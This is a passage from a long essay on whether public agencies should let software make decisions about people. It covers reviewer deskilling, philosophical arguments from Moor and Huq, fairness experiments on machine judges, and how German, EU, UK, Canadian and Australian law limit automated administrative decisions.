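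Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that the planned form of oversight works, and then to submit its case to public scrutiny. The agency could get some of the evidence by mixing files with known errors in with the ordinary ones, then counting how many errors its reviewers corrected and how many correct files they made wrong. For decisions with clear standards, it could then use the formula to tell whether review helped. For decisions without them, such as how many hours of care someone should get, it could at least test whether reviewers noticed a missing fact that should have changed their minds.

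### Losing the skill to review

Human review that works well today may become less effective over time. Cooley worried that people who rely on a machine gradually lose the ability to question it. The Allegheny screeners had learned to decide without the score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after its introduction would do as well.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* looked at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths but still did some examinations without it. The study compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn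 into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of 28 years. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the study's design and results.

The study did not assign doctors at random to use AI, so something else may have changed over those months. The patients before and after differed somewhat, but the later group had more men, which should have raised the rate because doctors find more adenomas in men. Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking for growths as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect what they find. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly.

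A larger Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

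| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The less experienced doctors gained from the AI only while they had it. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

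The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. If so, a hospital would have more reason to worry if its software failed for a morning than if it stopped using the software permanently. Both studies concern a visual skill, and a laboratory can confirm whether a growth was an adenoma, so they provide little evidence about whether a caseworker loses her judgement of need.

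A philosophical argument about judgement starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, by repeatedly weighing the particulars of real situations. Someone becomes generous, for example, by working out how much to give, to whom and when. If software takes over routine decisions about loans, hiring or care, people lose much of this practice. Their judgement might then get worse even in decisions that no software makes, and this would be a loss even if the software decided more fairly than they did.

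Lois Forer, a Pennsylvania judge, gave an armed robber less than the minimum sentence. The robber had used a toy gun, had recently lost his job and was frightened for his family. When a higher court ordered the minimum, Forer imposed it and then resigned. She left because she was no longer allowed to use the judgement she still had, which is a different danger from loss of skill. An office that restricts overrides may lose its best reviewers in the same way, long before anyone's skill has faded.

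One objection is that claimants should not have to provide officials with moral practice. If software really treats claimants more fairly, it seems wrong to deny them that for the sake of a caseworker's character. People can also practise judgement with their families and friends. And the idea that judging less at work leads to worse judgement elsewhere is a prediction, and the argument includes no measurements to support it.

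The objection is less convincing when the office still relies on the caseworker to catch the software's mistakes, because her skill then matters to claimants too. The office could withhold the recommendation in one claim in ten and have her decide those claims alone. She would keep in practice, and the office would learn how well she decides unaided. If unaided caseworkers were wrong in 15 per cent of claims and the usual process in 10 per cent, withholding the recommendation in 100 of every 1,000 claims would cause about five extra errors. Sánchez suggests regularly testing doctors' unassisted competence as a safety measure, but says that this too still needs a trial.

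## Arguments for reserving decisions for people, and replies

Suppose a benefit office tests its software for a year and finds that the software awards care at least as well as caseworkers do, by every measure the staff can think of. Accuracy would then be no reason to object to the software. Anyone who still wants a caseworker to decide has to explain what a claimant would lose if the software decided instead.

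### Moor's empirical approach

Weizenbaum thought that certain tasks should stay with people even if a computer reached the right answers. The philosopher James Moor disagreed. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), he argued that a computer's competence at making decisions is an empirical matter that people have to test. He thought the evidence supported neither Simon and Newell's confident predictions nor Dreyfus's pessimistic ones.

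Where standards are unclear, an evaluator has to look at the computer's justifications as well as its track record. Moor's example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. It contained more than 200 rules based on experts' criteria, and it could show a doctor how it reached its advice. In an early test, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 per cent of cases, although they sometimes disagreed among themselves about the right treatment.

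Moor disputed Weizenbaum's claim that a computer always decides on a basis nobody should accept. The basis could be the machine's inner workings or the justifications it offers, and Moor thought Weizenbaum had not shown that either must always be unacceptable. He argued that if a computer one day supported its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice, lawyers would have to assess those arguments on their merits. Weizenbaum had also called computers outsiders to human affairs. Moor replied that an outsider may lack information and still be competent, as a computer may be good at treating infections even though it never catches one.

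This is a good answer to the claim that a computer's grounds are "always and necessarily" unacceptable. It doesn't answer someone who thinks that a decision belongs to people whoever would make it better, because Moor assumes that the purpose of a decision is to get a good result. He says so openly, and calls his view instrumental. He used it to reject three rules that many people find attractive:

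| Computers should never make decisions that people... | Moor's counterexample |
|---|---|
| want to make themselves | A medical program that saves many more lives than doctors do |
| can make more competently | Factory work or space travel so dull or dangerous that sparing people is worth some loss of quality |
| cannot override | Self-driving cars that cause far fewer deaths, except when people override them |

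The counterexamples show that each rule has exceptions, but not how often an office will meet them. The last counterexample has little to do with care claims, because an override on a motorway takes effect at once and may kill someone, whereas a caseworker can think for a week and a tribunal can reverse her decision.

Moor did accept that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which of them take priority, because we have no further goals by which to judge such a decision. He thought this one limit would restrict computers very little, since people rarely change their basic values.

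### Whether software can avoid ranking values

In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025), the philosopher Deborah Johnson doubts that people could keep the choice of values to themselves, arguing that values are too closely intertwined with computer decision making.

A small example supports her. Suppose the office has ten hours of care a week left and two claimants. The hours would cut Ruth's risk of a serious fall this year from 30 to 10 per cent. Alan is in no danger, but the hours would let him leave his flat twice a week, which he can't do now. If the software gives the hours to Ruth, it treats her 20-point reduction in risk as worth more than about a hundred outings for Alan. Everyone in the office agrees that safety and company both matter, and the software hasn't changed anybody's basic values, but it has ranked one above the other in this case. Moor's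 rule seems to forbid that too.

Moor could answer that people should set the priority in advance and let the software apply it. A committee that writes a points table does this, whether or not its members notice. But with a learned model or a language model, the priority may appear only in the results. Many people also could not say how many outings are worth a given risk until they had met Ruth and Alan.

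Moor's limit therefore depends on what "priorities" means. If the word covers only very broad questions, such as whether human life matters more than efficiency, the limit rules out almost nothing an office would want to automate. If it covers every trade-off between safety and company, the limit rules out much of the office's work. Neither reading neatly divides decisions between computers and people. The limit makes more sense as a duty on the people in charge to find out how their software trades one good against another, and to change it if they disagree. They could lower Ruth's benefit in a series of test files until the software gave the hours to Alan.

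### What it costs to insist on a person

Keeping a decision with people can also do harm. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, it went back to human decisions, which had a far lower success rate. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, mentions the case while asking whether the law should entitle people to have a person decide about them. If a crew dug up a good pipe while a family nearby still had a defective one, that family would have had a serious complaint, even though a person had chosen where to dig.

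Finding pipes takes less judgement than awarding care, but avoidable mistakes matter in both. If claimants fall more often when caseworkers decide their care than when software does, reserving the decision for people leads to more injuries, such as broken hips. Defenders of human decisions may think these additional injuries are worth accepting, but they have to acknowledge them.

Claimants also have an interest in how the office treats other people. Two women with the same needs should get the same help, but they may not if different caseworkers handle their claims. Huq's example is American federal sentencing, where judges had to follow fixed guidelines until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq doubts that judges were responding to real differences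 between offenders.

Delay also harms claimants. Someone who waits six months for a careful ruling on her unemployment benefit may lose her flat before it arrives. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI draft such rulings from hearing transcripts and other evidence, which would cut the time for each from three hours to five minutes. At that rate, a referee who now completes two or three rulings in an eight-hour day could in theory sign 96.

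The referee would still have to agree with each draft before signing it. But nobody can read a transcript properly in five minutes, so most of the time saved is time the referee would have spent considering the case. Under the plan, the agency would also investigate whenever a referee disagreed with the AI, which gives a busy referee a reason to agree. The state could reasonably decide that faster payments are worth this, but it would be misleading to call the result a referee's decision.

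Opponents of automation often argue that a person can at least explain her decision. But people often find their reasons after they have decided, and nobody can inspect a judge's brain to check. For this reason, Eugene Volokh, the law professor who analysed slippery slopes, proposed in his 2019 article "Chief Justice Robots" testing an AI judge by its written opinions. If expert evaluators who don't know who wrote each opinion find the AI's as persuasive as those of human judges, he thinks it shouldn't matter how the AI produced them. He would require AI judges to be "at least as fair as human judges", not perfectly fair.

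Volokh's test is a practical version of Moor's advice to examine justifications where standards are unclear. Its weakness is that an opinion can be persuasive and wrong. Language models write fluently on either side of most disputes, so the evaluators would need to check both how well an AI had argued and whether it had argued for the right side.

Huq also wants to judge decisions by their quality. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese summarises Huq's position as being that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Coglianese had argued with David Lehr in 2017 that American agencies could use machine learning within existing law. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object that people who make such arguments often infer that machines would do better from the premise that people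 decide badly. They say this comparison leaves out the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about human beings. It is fair to include those considerations when judging which decision is better, but a caseworker who ignores them is no better than software that does the same.

### Someone to answer for the decision

One argument for reserving decisions for people rests on a point Moor himself made, that a computer can cause harm but has no legal or moral responsibility, and nobody can sue it. If software refuses a woman the care she needs and she falls on the stairs, somebody should have to explain the refusal, compensate her and prevent the next accident. According to Catholic World News, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October 2026 that legal personhood for AI risks obscuring human responsibility and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must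 stay under human oversight.

However, people already answer for machines they don't operate. When a lift fails and injures a passenger, the owner of the building may have to pay, although nobody decided to cause the injury. A law could similarly make a benefit office liable for every award its software makes. This would probably protect claimants better than requiring the signature of a caseworker who has eight minutes for each file and takes the blame for faults she had no power to correct.

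Liability of this kind provides compensation but not an explanation. The head of the office can say that the software has an excellent record and that she stands by it, but she can't give her own reasons for awarding this woman four hours, because she never considered the case. Unlike a passenger injured in a lift, a refused claimant often wants to know why this happened to her, since the office has treated her need as less pressing than someone else's.

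Moor's remedy was for people to keep asking how anyone had shown that a computer was competent, and why using it was better than leaving the decision to a person. His example was a company that says a computer has decided on a 20 per cent layoff, when the computer has only listed the least senior fifth of its staff. He also warned that economic pressure would discourage people from asking. An office that has dismissed most of its caseworkers to save money is unlikely to look hard for reasons to rehire them.

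### Reasons and a hearing

Huq's article begins the case for a human decision with a story taken from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance because she had failed an automated background check. The check was wrong, and the error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

Huq finds the case troubling but doesn't think it justifies a general right to a human decision. He points out that officials often act without giving reasons, as when a trial judge rejects an objection or the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He also argues that software has reasons behind it, which its designers supplied when they chose its data and goal. This is true of the general policy, but it doesn't help Taylor much, since no designer had a reason to give her a failed check she didn't deserve.

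Huq also questions whether a human hearing always respects the person. An official may dislike the claimant, or discuss her failings in front of strangers. Someone ashamed of needing benefits might prefer a computer. He cites Woebot, a therapy program whose users found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. This suggests letting claimants choose between a person and a machine, since some would surely prefer a person.

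His main objection is that appeals create errors as well as correcting them, and that the wrong people may appeal. Suppose software refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. A reviewer grants 80 per cent of the deserving appeals and, by mistake, 20 per cent of the others. The result depends on who appeals:

| | Deserving claimants appeal readily | Deserving claimants rarely appeal |
|---|---|---|
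| Appeals from people wrongly refused | 40 | 10 |
| Appeals from people rightly refused | 60 | 190 |
| Errors corrected | 32 | 8 |
| New errors | 12 | 38 |
| Errors left, out of 50 at the start | 30 | 80 |

Huq expects wealth, education and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of their claims. That may well be right, but an office could influence who appeals by telling each refused claimant which record counted against her. People with a mistake in their file would then know they had grounds to appeal.

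Huq would rather put the effort into testing and improving the whole system. He thinks it matters most whether the system that classified Taylor was flawed, not whether it made a mistake in her case. He compares this with criminal trials, where requiring proof only "beyond reasonable doubt" means accepting some wrongful convictions. But a court that accepts the risk of error doesn't have to accept a particular error once somebody has found it. If Taylor can show that the check was wrong about her, the system's average accuracy doesn't justify refusing her a home.

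Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to rules for the system as a whole. Having both suits Taylor's case better than having only one. An audit can find a fault that affects thousands of people, while Taylor is more likely than any auditor to spot a fault in her own file. A right to contest also doesn't require a person to make the original decision. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the European right to a human decision has failed both to secure accuracy and to protect dignity, and he wants other legal mechanisms that foster human agency.

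A language model could now conduct the hearing itself. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought the distinctive feature of adjudication was that it let the affected person present evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in her favour. A program that ignored her arguments would make this pointless. A current model can respond to them and change its answer, although it may also give way to a bad argument. A model could eventually provide a good hearing if the purpose is to let the claimant influence the result, but it is much less clear that talking to software would be enough if the purpose is for her community to acknowledge her as a member.

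### Cases that no rule foresaw

Taylor needed someone to correct a fact, and everyone knew which fact mattered. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, defends human judgement for the sake of what he calls individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits instead of generalising from earlier ones. A learned model seems unable to do this because it works by generalising.

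Huq replies that people generalise too. A caseworker who suspects a claimant of exaggerating usually draws on other claimants she has known. A model can also use detailed information about an individual, and a person may have only statistics.

He does think the argument has some force when an official has to establish what someone did. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. The owner is out and assumes that the screen is blue. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. The owner's guess is probably right, but the owner would have guessed blue even if the screen had been red.

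The averages in Robodebt had the same defect. The software would have given Daniel, the invented claimant, the same average whether or not he had worked while claiming benefit. Huq thinks this weakens deterrence, because people have little reason to behave well if the evidence against them will be the same either way. He sees no such objection to using statistics to make predictions, such as whether a defendant will return to court.

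Language models make the contrast between individual and general evidence less sharp, because they can read a claimant's own letter. But cases that nobody foresaw are still difficult. Suppose a claimant spends every afternoon looking after a disabled neighbour. With a few more hours of help she could carry on, and both could stay in their homes, but the rules mention only her own needs.

A model might well flag the neighbour and generate an argument that she is relevant. But counting her would change what the scheme is for, and software that did so could apply the change to thousands of claims overnight. A caseworker who counts the neighbour does so in one case and gives a reason, which a manager or tribunal can accept or reject before the practice spreads. Huq acknowledges that human decisions can help the law develop in this way. He thinks other institutions could do the same, so he treats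 it as a matter of good design rather than an individual's right. For example, a panel could decide only the unusual cases, provided that a person or system identified them.

Huq's proposal is also limited in scope. He suggests replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which at a minimum means the system meets common industry standards and doesn't rely on flawed training data. He would use machines for predictions based on plentiful data, and he excludes decisions with an ethical or other normative element. Deciding how much care a woman should get has such an element, so his argument doesn't support automating it.

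Huq's reason for excluding normative questions is technical, so it may not last. In 2020 he saw no prospect of machines handling such questions in the foreseeable future. Language models now produce answers to them and arguments defending those answers. Someone who thinks the answers are good enough could drop the exclusion and keep the rest of Huq's argument. Resisting this requires a reason for human decisions that doesn't depend on what machines can do.

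### Deciders who could change places

The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson expected arguments about machines' mistakes to weaken as the technology improved. In a 2019 article on what they call role-reversible judgement, they argue instead that in a democracy, people who make decisions about others should be subject to such decisions themselves. A juror may one day be a defendant, and a caseworker may fall ill and apply for care, but software can't be in either position, however well it decides.

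Many human deciders are also unlikely to face the kind of decision they make. A judge with a good salary and a secure pension, for example, will probably never apply for social housing. The argument therefore supports juries, or panels that include former claimants, more than it supports officials in general. Software also has human authors, and a councillor who votes for a points table may need a flat herself one day. But when she votes, she is thinking about thousands of households rather than imagining how the rule would affect a particular mother with two children.

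The idea that decisions about people should be made by someone who could one day be in their place explains quite well why people want humans to decide on punishment, which condemns an offender as well as restraining him. It is less convincing for routine payments. A claimant might happily give up having such a caseworker if she could get her money three months sooner, and it would be odd to insist on one for her sake.

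### Institutions that depend on judgement

Automation may also do harm beyond the individual case. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and a free press. The law professor Paul Horwitz discusses their three charges in a review for Jotwell. The first is that AI erodes expertise, because people who hand over their thinking no longer pass on their know-how to the next generation. The second is that it removes the points in a decision at which somebody might reflect, object or change course. The third is that it isolates people, who get used to personalised machines and lose patience with colleagues and rules.

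Better software would not resolve these objections. Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* reports that Hartzog and Silbey think the damage mostly comes from AI that is working as intended. In the invented housing council, a perfect ranking would remove the reason for the weekly meetings, where new officers could learn what to count as need and experienced ones might discover that a rule had begun to produce absurd results.

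Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they are supposed to work, and neglect how universities and courts work now. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to imperfect AI is no help at all, rather than a competent lawyer. Horwitz thinks this somewhat misses the point, which is AI's effect on the roles and norms that hold an institution together. But he also believes that people's commitment to those roles was declining long before AI, and that AI is making the decline worse.

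Perlman favours weighing the costs and benefits of each use of AI. Horwitz suggests that Hartzog and Silbey are better read as calling for precaution, on the grounds that losing these institutions would be catastrophic and irreversible. A prediction about democracy as a whole is hard to test, but a single office could go through five years of meeting minutes and count how often an official's objection led to a change in the rules. If this never happened, the office would lose little by using the software. If it happened every few months, then before the office stops holding the meetings, it needs another way to learn that its rules are failing.

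### How fair people find a machine judge

Several of these arguments assume that people feel wronged when a machine decides about them. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested this with two experiments in the United States. In the first, 1,710 people each read a story about a man who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every story. The stories varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decider reached the result. They described both kinds of decider as highly competent. The second experiment used only the bail story, with 5,086 people.

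Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The table shows how much each change moved the average rating:

| Change to the story | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a person | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| People can follow how the decider reached the result | +0.31 | +0.30 |

People thought the algorithm modestly less fair than a human judge. The gap was about the same for the camera dispute as for the prison sentence, although the first was about a smudged lens and the second about how much John was to blame. A hearing improved the algorithm's ratings too, even though John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Chen and colleagues found no clear evidence that a hearing improved a human judge's ratings more than the algorithm's.

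In the second experiment, an algorithm that gave John a hearing and reached its decision in an understandable way got about the same rating as a human judge who did neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It matters in practice because many courts and agencies don't have time to give everyone a hearing, and software might be able to. But when the algorithm and the judge followed the same procedure, people on average still preferred the judge.

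Chen and colleagues also estimated what explains the gap. Beliefs about the decider's accuracy accounted for about 29 per cent of it, and beliefs about how thoroughly the decider had considered the facts for another 27 per cent. Beliefs about whether the decider had understood John's perspective accounted for 12 per cent, and beliefs about whether John would feel he had been able to put his case for only 2 per cent. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that the data can't confirm. If they are roughly right, the gap should narrow as people come to see machines as accurate, and Coglianese expects that the public may in time call for decisions by AI.

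In 2020 and 2021, before most people had used a language model, the participants spent a few minutes reading about a stranger. Someone might react quite differently if a machine had decided her own case against her.

Perceived fairness is worth measuring because people are more willing to accept decisions and obey the law when they think the procedure is fair. But it doesn't settle who should decide, because a procedure can seem fairer than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a designer could win people over with long hearings that never change the outcome or with soothing but untrue explanations. A language model could easily supply both. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study couldn't tell whether anything John said had influenced the algorithm, but the hearing still raised their fairness ratings.

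## How administrative law separates calculation from discretion

Many legal systems already limit what a computer may decide about a person, but they use different criteria. Germany's limits depend on the type of decision, those in European data protection law on how much a human takes part in it, and Canada's on how much harm it could do. Courts also apply general rules of public law, most of which predate computers.

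### Germany's rule on discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, comes close to writing Cooley's division of labour into law. An authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". An authority has a margin of assessment when it applies a vague standard and the courts largely accept its view, as they do with exam grading.

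The Act also requires an authority that automates decisions to consider relevant facts that a person reports but the automatic procedure would miss. The hypothetical housing council would have struggled to comply, because its form had no box for the brother's drinking.

These limits still leave some judgements open to automation. German courts assume that most vague legal terms have one correct application in each case, and review the authority's answer in full. Suppose a law grants a fixed allowance to anyone who "cannot dress without considerable difficulty". Somebody has to judge what counts as considerable, but the authority has no margin of assessment, because a court can replace its answer. Software could therefore decide the claim if another law authorised it.

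Section 35a covers only fully automated decisions, so an authority can avoid it by having an official approve each draft, even if the approval takes only a few seconds. The legislature can also remove the discretion by replacing "consider the family's circumstances" with a table of points. An authority can't do this with an internal guideline, because the statute would still give it the discretion. The change therefore has to go through a lawmaking process, which gives people a chance to object.

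Taxes and social benefits have their own rules. Under section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, an authority may fully automate a decision unless there is reason for an official to deal with the individual case. The section doesn't mention discretion, but a claim that requires it would normally be such a reason. Taxpayers can create a reason themselves by writing in a free-text field on the tax return, a simple way to take an unusual case out of the automatic process.

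### Decisions without meaningful human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not a decision involves discretion. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Public offices usually act under a law, so a parliament can allow automated benefit decisions by passing a law with suitable safeguards.

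The word "solely" could let an office avoid the rule by adding a person at the end. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. A person identified only as OQ had been unable to get a loan and wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank could say that a person had made the decision, and SCHUFA, the only one of the two able to explain the score, could say that it had decided nothing.

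In the invented housing council, officers eventually departed from the score in only 1 case in 100, so the score would probably count as a decision. But the court gave no percentage. Its case also concerned a score that one organisation supplied to another, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to an office that uses its own software.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no *meaningful human involvement*. Most automated decisions are lawful if the organisation provides safeguards, but Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Article 22D lets a minister make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, so a later government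 could make the test stricter or weaker without a new Act.

Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, writes that Article 22C lets people get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. But he points out that these safeguards don't apply where a person was meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the result.

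A caseworker who approves everything unread isn't meaningfully involved, so in principle the Article 22C safeguards still apply, though a claimant would find it hard to prove what the caseworker did. The gap in protection is larger when a conscientious caseworker spends half an hour on a file and is still swayed by the software's low proposal. The claimant then loses the safeguards, even though she may receive several fewer hours a week because of the software.

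### Canada's impact levels and the EU AI Act

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019, avoids this gap by covering systems that assist a decision-maker as well as systems that replace one. Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire that covers, among other things, whom the decisions affect and how easily the department could reverse them. The resulting score places the system at one of four impact levels. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV, where the effects are serious and hard to reverse.

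A rule that assigns decisions to people or software according to the stakes can require a person where no judgement is needed and allow software where it is. An income test may decide whether a family can pay its rent, but applying it takes only arithmetic. A small grant for a village festival has low stakes, but somebody still has to judge which festival deserves it. The high stakes are a good reason for extra care with the income test, but a person who redoes the sum may add little.

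The department scores its own system, and the score can change whether a person has to make the decision. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the points available for reducing risk, the questionnaire takes 15 per cent off the system's impact score. A system that scores 55 per cent would be at level III, but the deduction brings it below 50 per cent and into level II, where no person has to decide. The deduction may reward real precautions, such as better testing, but it means a calculation determines which cases need a person's judgement. The directive is also government policy, not a statute, and it doesn't bind the provinces, which run much of Canada's welfare system.

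The EU's AI Act of 2024 also bases its requirements on the stakes. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The office that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This duty was due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for benefit systems and most other uses on the list.

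The Act doesn't require a person to decide each case. An office could comply with Article 14 by having trained staff watch over thousands of automated awards, provided they could step in. The staff might not notice a bad award, given how poorly reviewers have done in many experiments.

The Act also doesn't cover software that only applies rules written by people, because this falls outside its definition of AI. The invented council's points table and the kind of averaging used in Robodebt would probably both be exempt. A provider can also claim an exemption for a system that only performs a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for an assessment, unless the system profiles people.

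### Fettering, delegation and the duty to inquire

General public law doesn't depend on a definition of AI. In Britain, Australia and other common-law countries, an authority with discretion may not "fetter" it by following a policy so rigidly that it ignores individual cases. In 1970 Britain's highest court considered the Board of Trade's policy of refusing investment grants for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders, but they cost about £20 each. The court upheld the refusal because an authority may have a rule as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say.

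By this standard, an office may start from a formula, but somebody must be able to depart from it. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a submission from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, quotes the ombudsman of New South Wales, who says that a system's outputs are unlawful if automation means that an official "does not in practice" exercise genuine discretion. This could apply to the housing council before it removed the override, when its officers had stopped challenging the score.

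In a 2025 report subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't", Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman found that an employment department had unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' payments. Parliament had given officials discretion over whether to cancel payments, but the software kept cancelling them automatically.

The rule against fettering protects discretion only where the law grants it, so it does not apply when a statute fixes the result, as in Australian aged care. A claimant also has to show that the office never really considered departing from the formula, and an office can make this difficult by adding a standard sentence to every letter saying that it did.

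A related rule prevents officials from delegating their discretion without legal authority. Mondaq's *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare* describes how a Quebec court applied it to AI. An arbitrator had used AI to draft his reasons for rejecting a care provider's claim for about C$1.2 million, and the reasons cited legal provisions and four earlier decisions that did not exist. The court set the award aside. It accepted that he could use AI for research and administrative tasks, but held that he could not delegate the drafting of his decision. The rule doesn't cover purely administrative work, so it follows the line between calculation and judgement more closely than most rules do, although a statute can authorise officials to delegate their discretion.

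Officials must also ask the right question before deciding, and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock described this duty in a case from the 1970s. A newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, wanted to keep its grammar schools. Britain's education secretary ordered it to replace them with comprehensives, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate and he doubted that the council could select pupils in time. The courts ruled against him because he had not established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers.

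Samiul Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, this duty extends to the AI system itself, so officials should find out whether the system is suitable and reliable enough for their use. Before relying on software to propose hours of care, for instance, an office might need to know whether anyone had tested it on people with progressive illnesses. In a partial precedent, the Court of Appeal held in 2020 that South Wales Police had breached a separate equality duty because it had not tried to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex.

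The duty applies when a person signs the decision, so it could partly fill the gap in the UK's data protection rules. Courts have also said that having the right information is more important when discretion is wide, so the duty matters most for decisions that require the most judgement. But it is easy to satisfy, because the authority chooses how far to inquire and a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig suggests that courts may need a stricter standard where AI threatens fundamental rights. Samiul Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because information about a system becomes central to a decision that relies heavily on it. That is plausible where an authority never tested its software, but the existing standard would help a claimant much less if the authority had commissioned one mediocre test and relied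 on the result.

In Australian law, it is also unclear whether a computer's output is a decision at all. In 2014 the tax office sent a man named Pintarich a letter saying that he could settle his debt by paying about A$839,000, including interest. An official had entered some details, and a computer had produced the letter from a template. After he paid, the tax office demanded more interest. In 2018 the Federal Court ruled against him by two to one. The majority held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion, and that nobody had gone through that process on whether to waive the remaining interest.

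Because the court required a mental process for a decision, the agency was not bound by its own letter. If an output produced without thought isn't a decision, a person harmed by one may have no decision to challenge. The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, argued that the legal idea of a decision has to change as technology changes how offices make decisions.

### Australia's disability insurance law

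Australia's parliament often deals with this problem by passing a law that treats a computer's action as an official's. By 2024, federal statutes contained 46 provisions allowing computers to make decisions, according to Brennan and colleagues. The 2026 amendments to the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities, go further by allowing a computer program to make an "evaluative determination". This means exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind.

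The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) gives the government's reasons. The agency that runs the scheme handles more than 660,000 payment claims a day and says it could not process them by hand. Even at one minute per claim, the work would occupy about 1,375 people for eight hours a day. Many of these claims need no judgement in the ordinary sense. But the law requires the agency's chief executive to be "satisfied" that a claim arrived on time, and because being satisfied is a state of mind, a program that compares two dates is making an evaluative determination.

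The law also limits how a program may make a decision. The chief executive must first issue a "standard operating procedure instrument", which works like a decision tree. For example, the answer might always be yes in circumstances A to D and always no in circumstances E to H. Any other case goes to a person. The circumstances must be objective enough for a computer to detect, and the outcome must be consistent with how the chief executive could decide. In the memorandum's example, a program approves a piece of equipment if it costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan.

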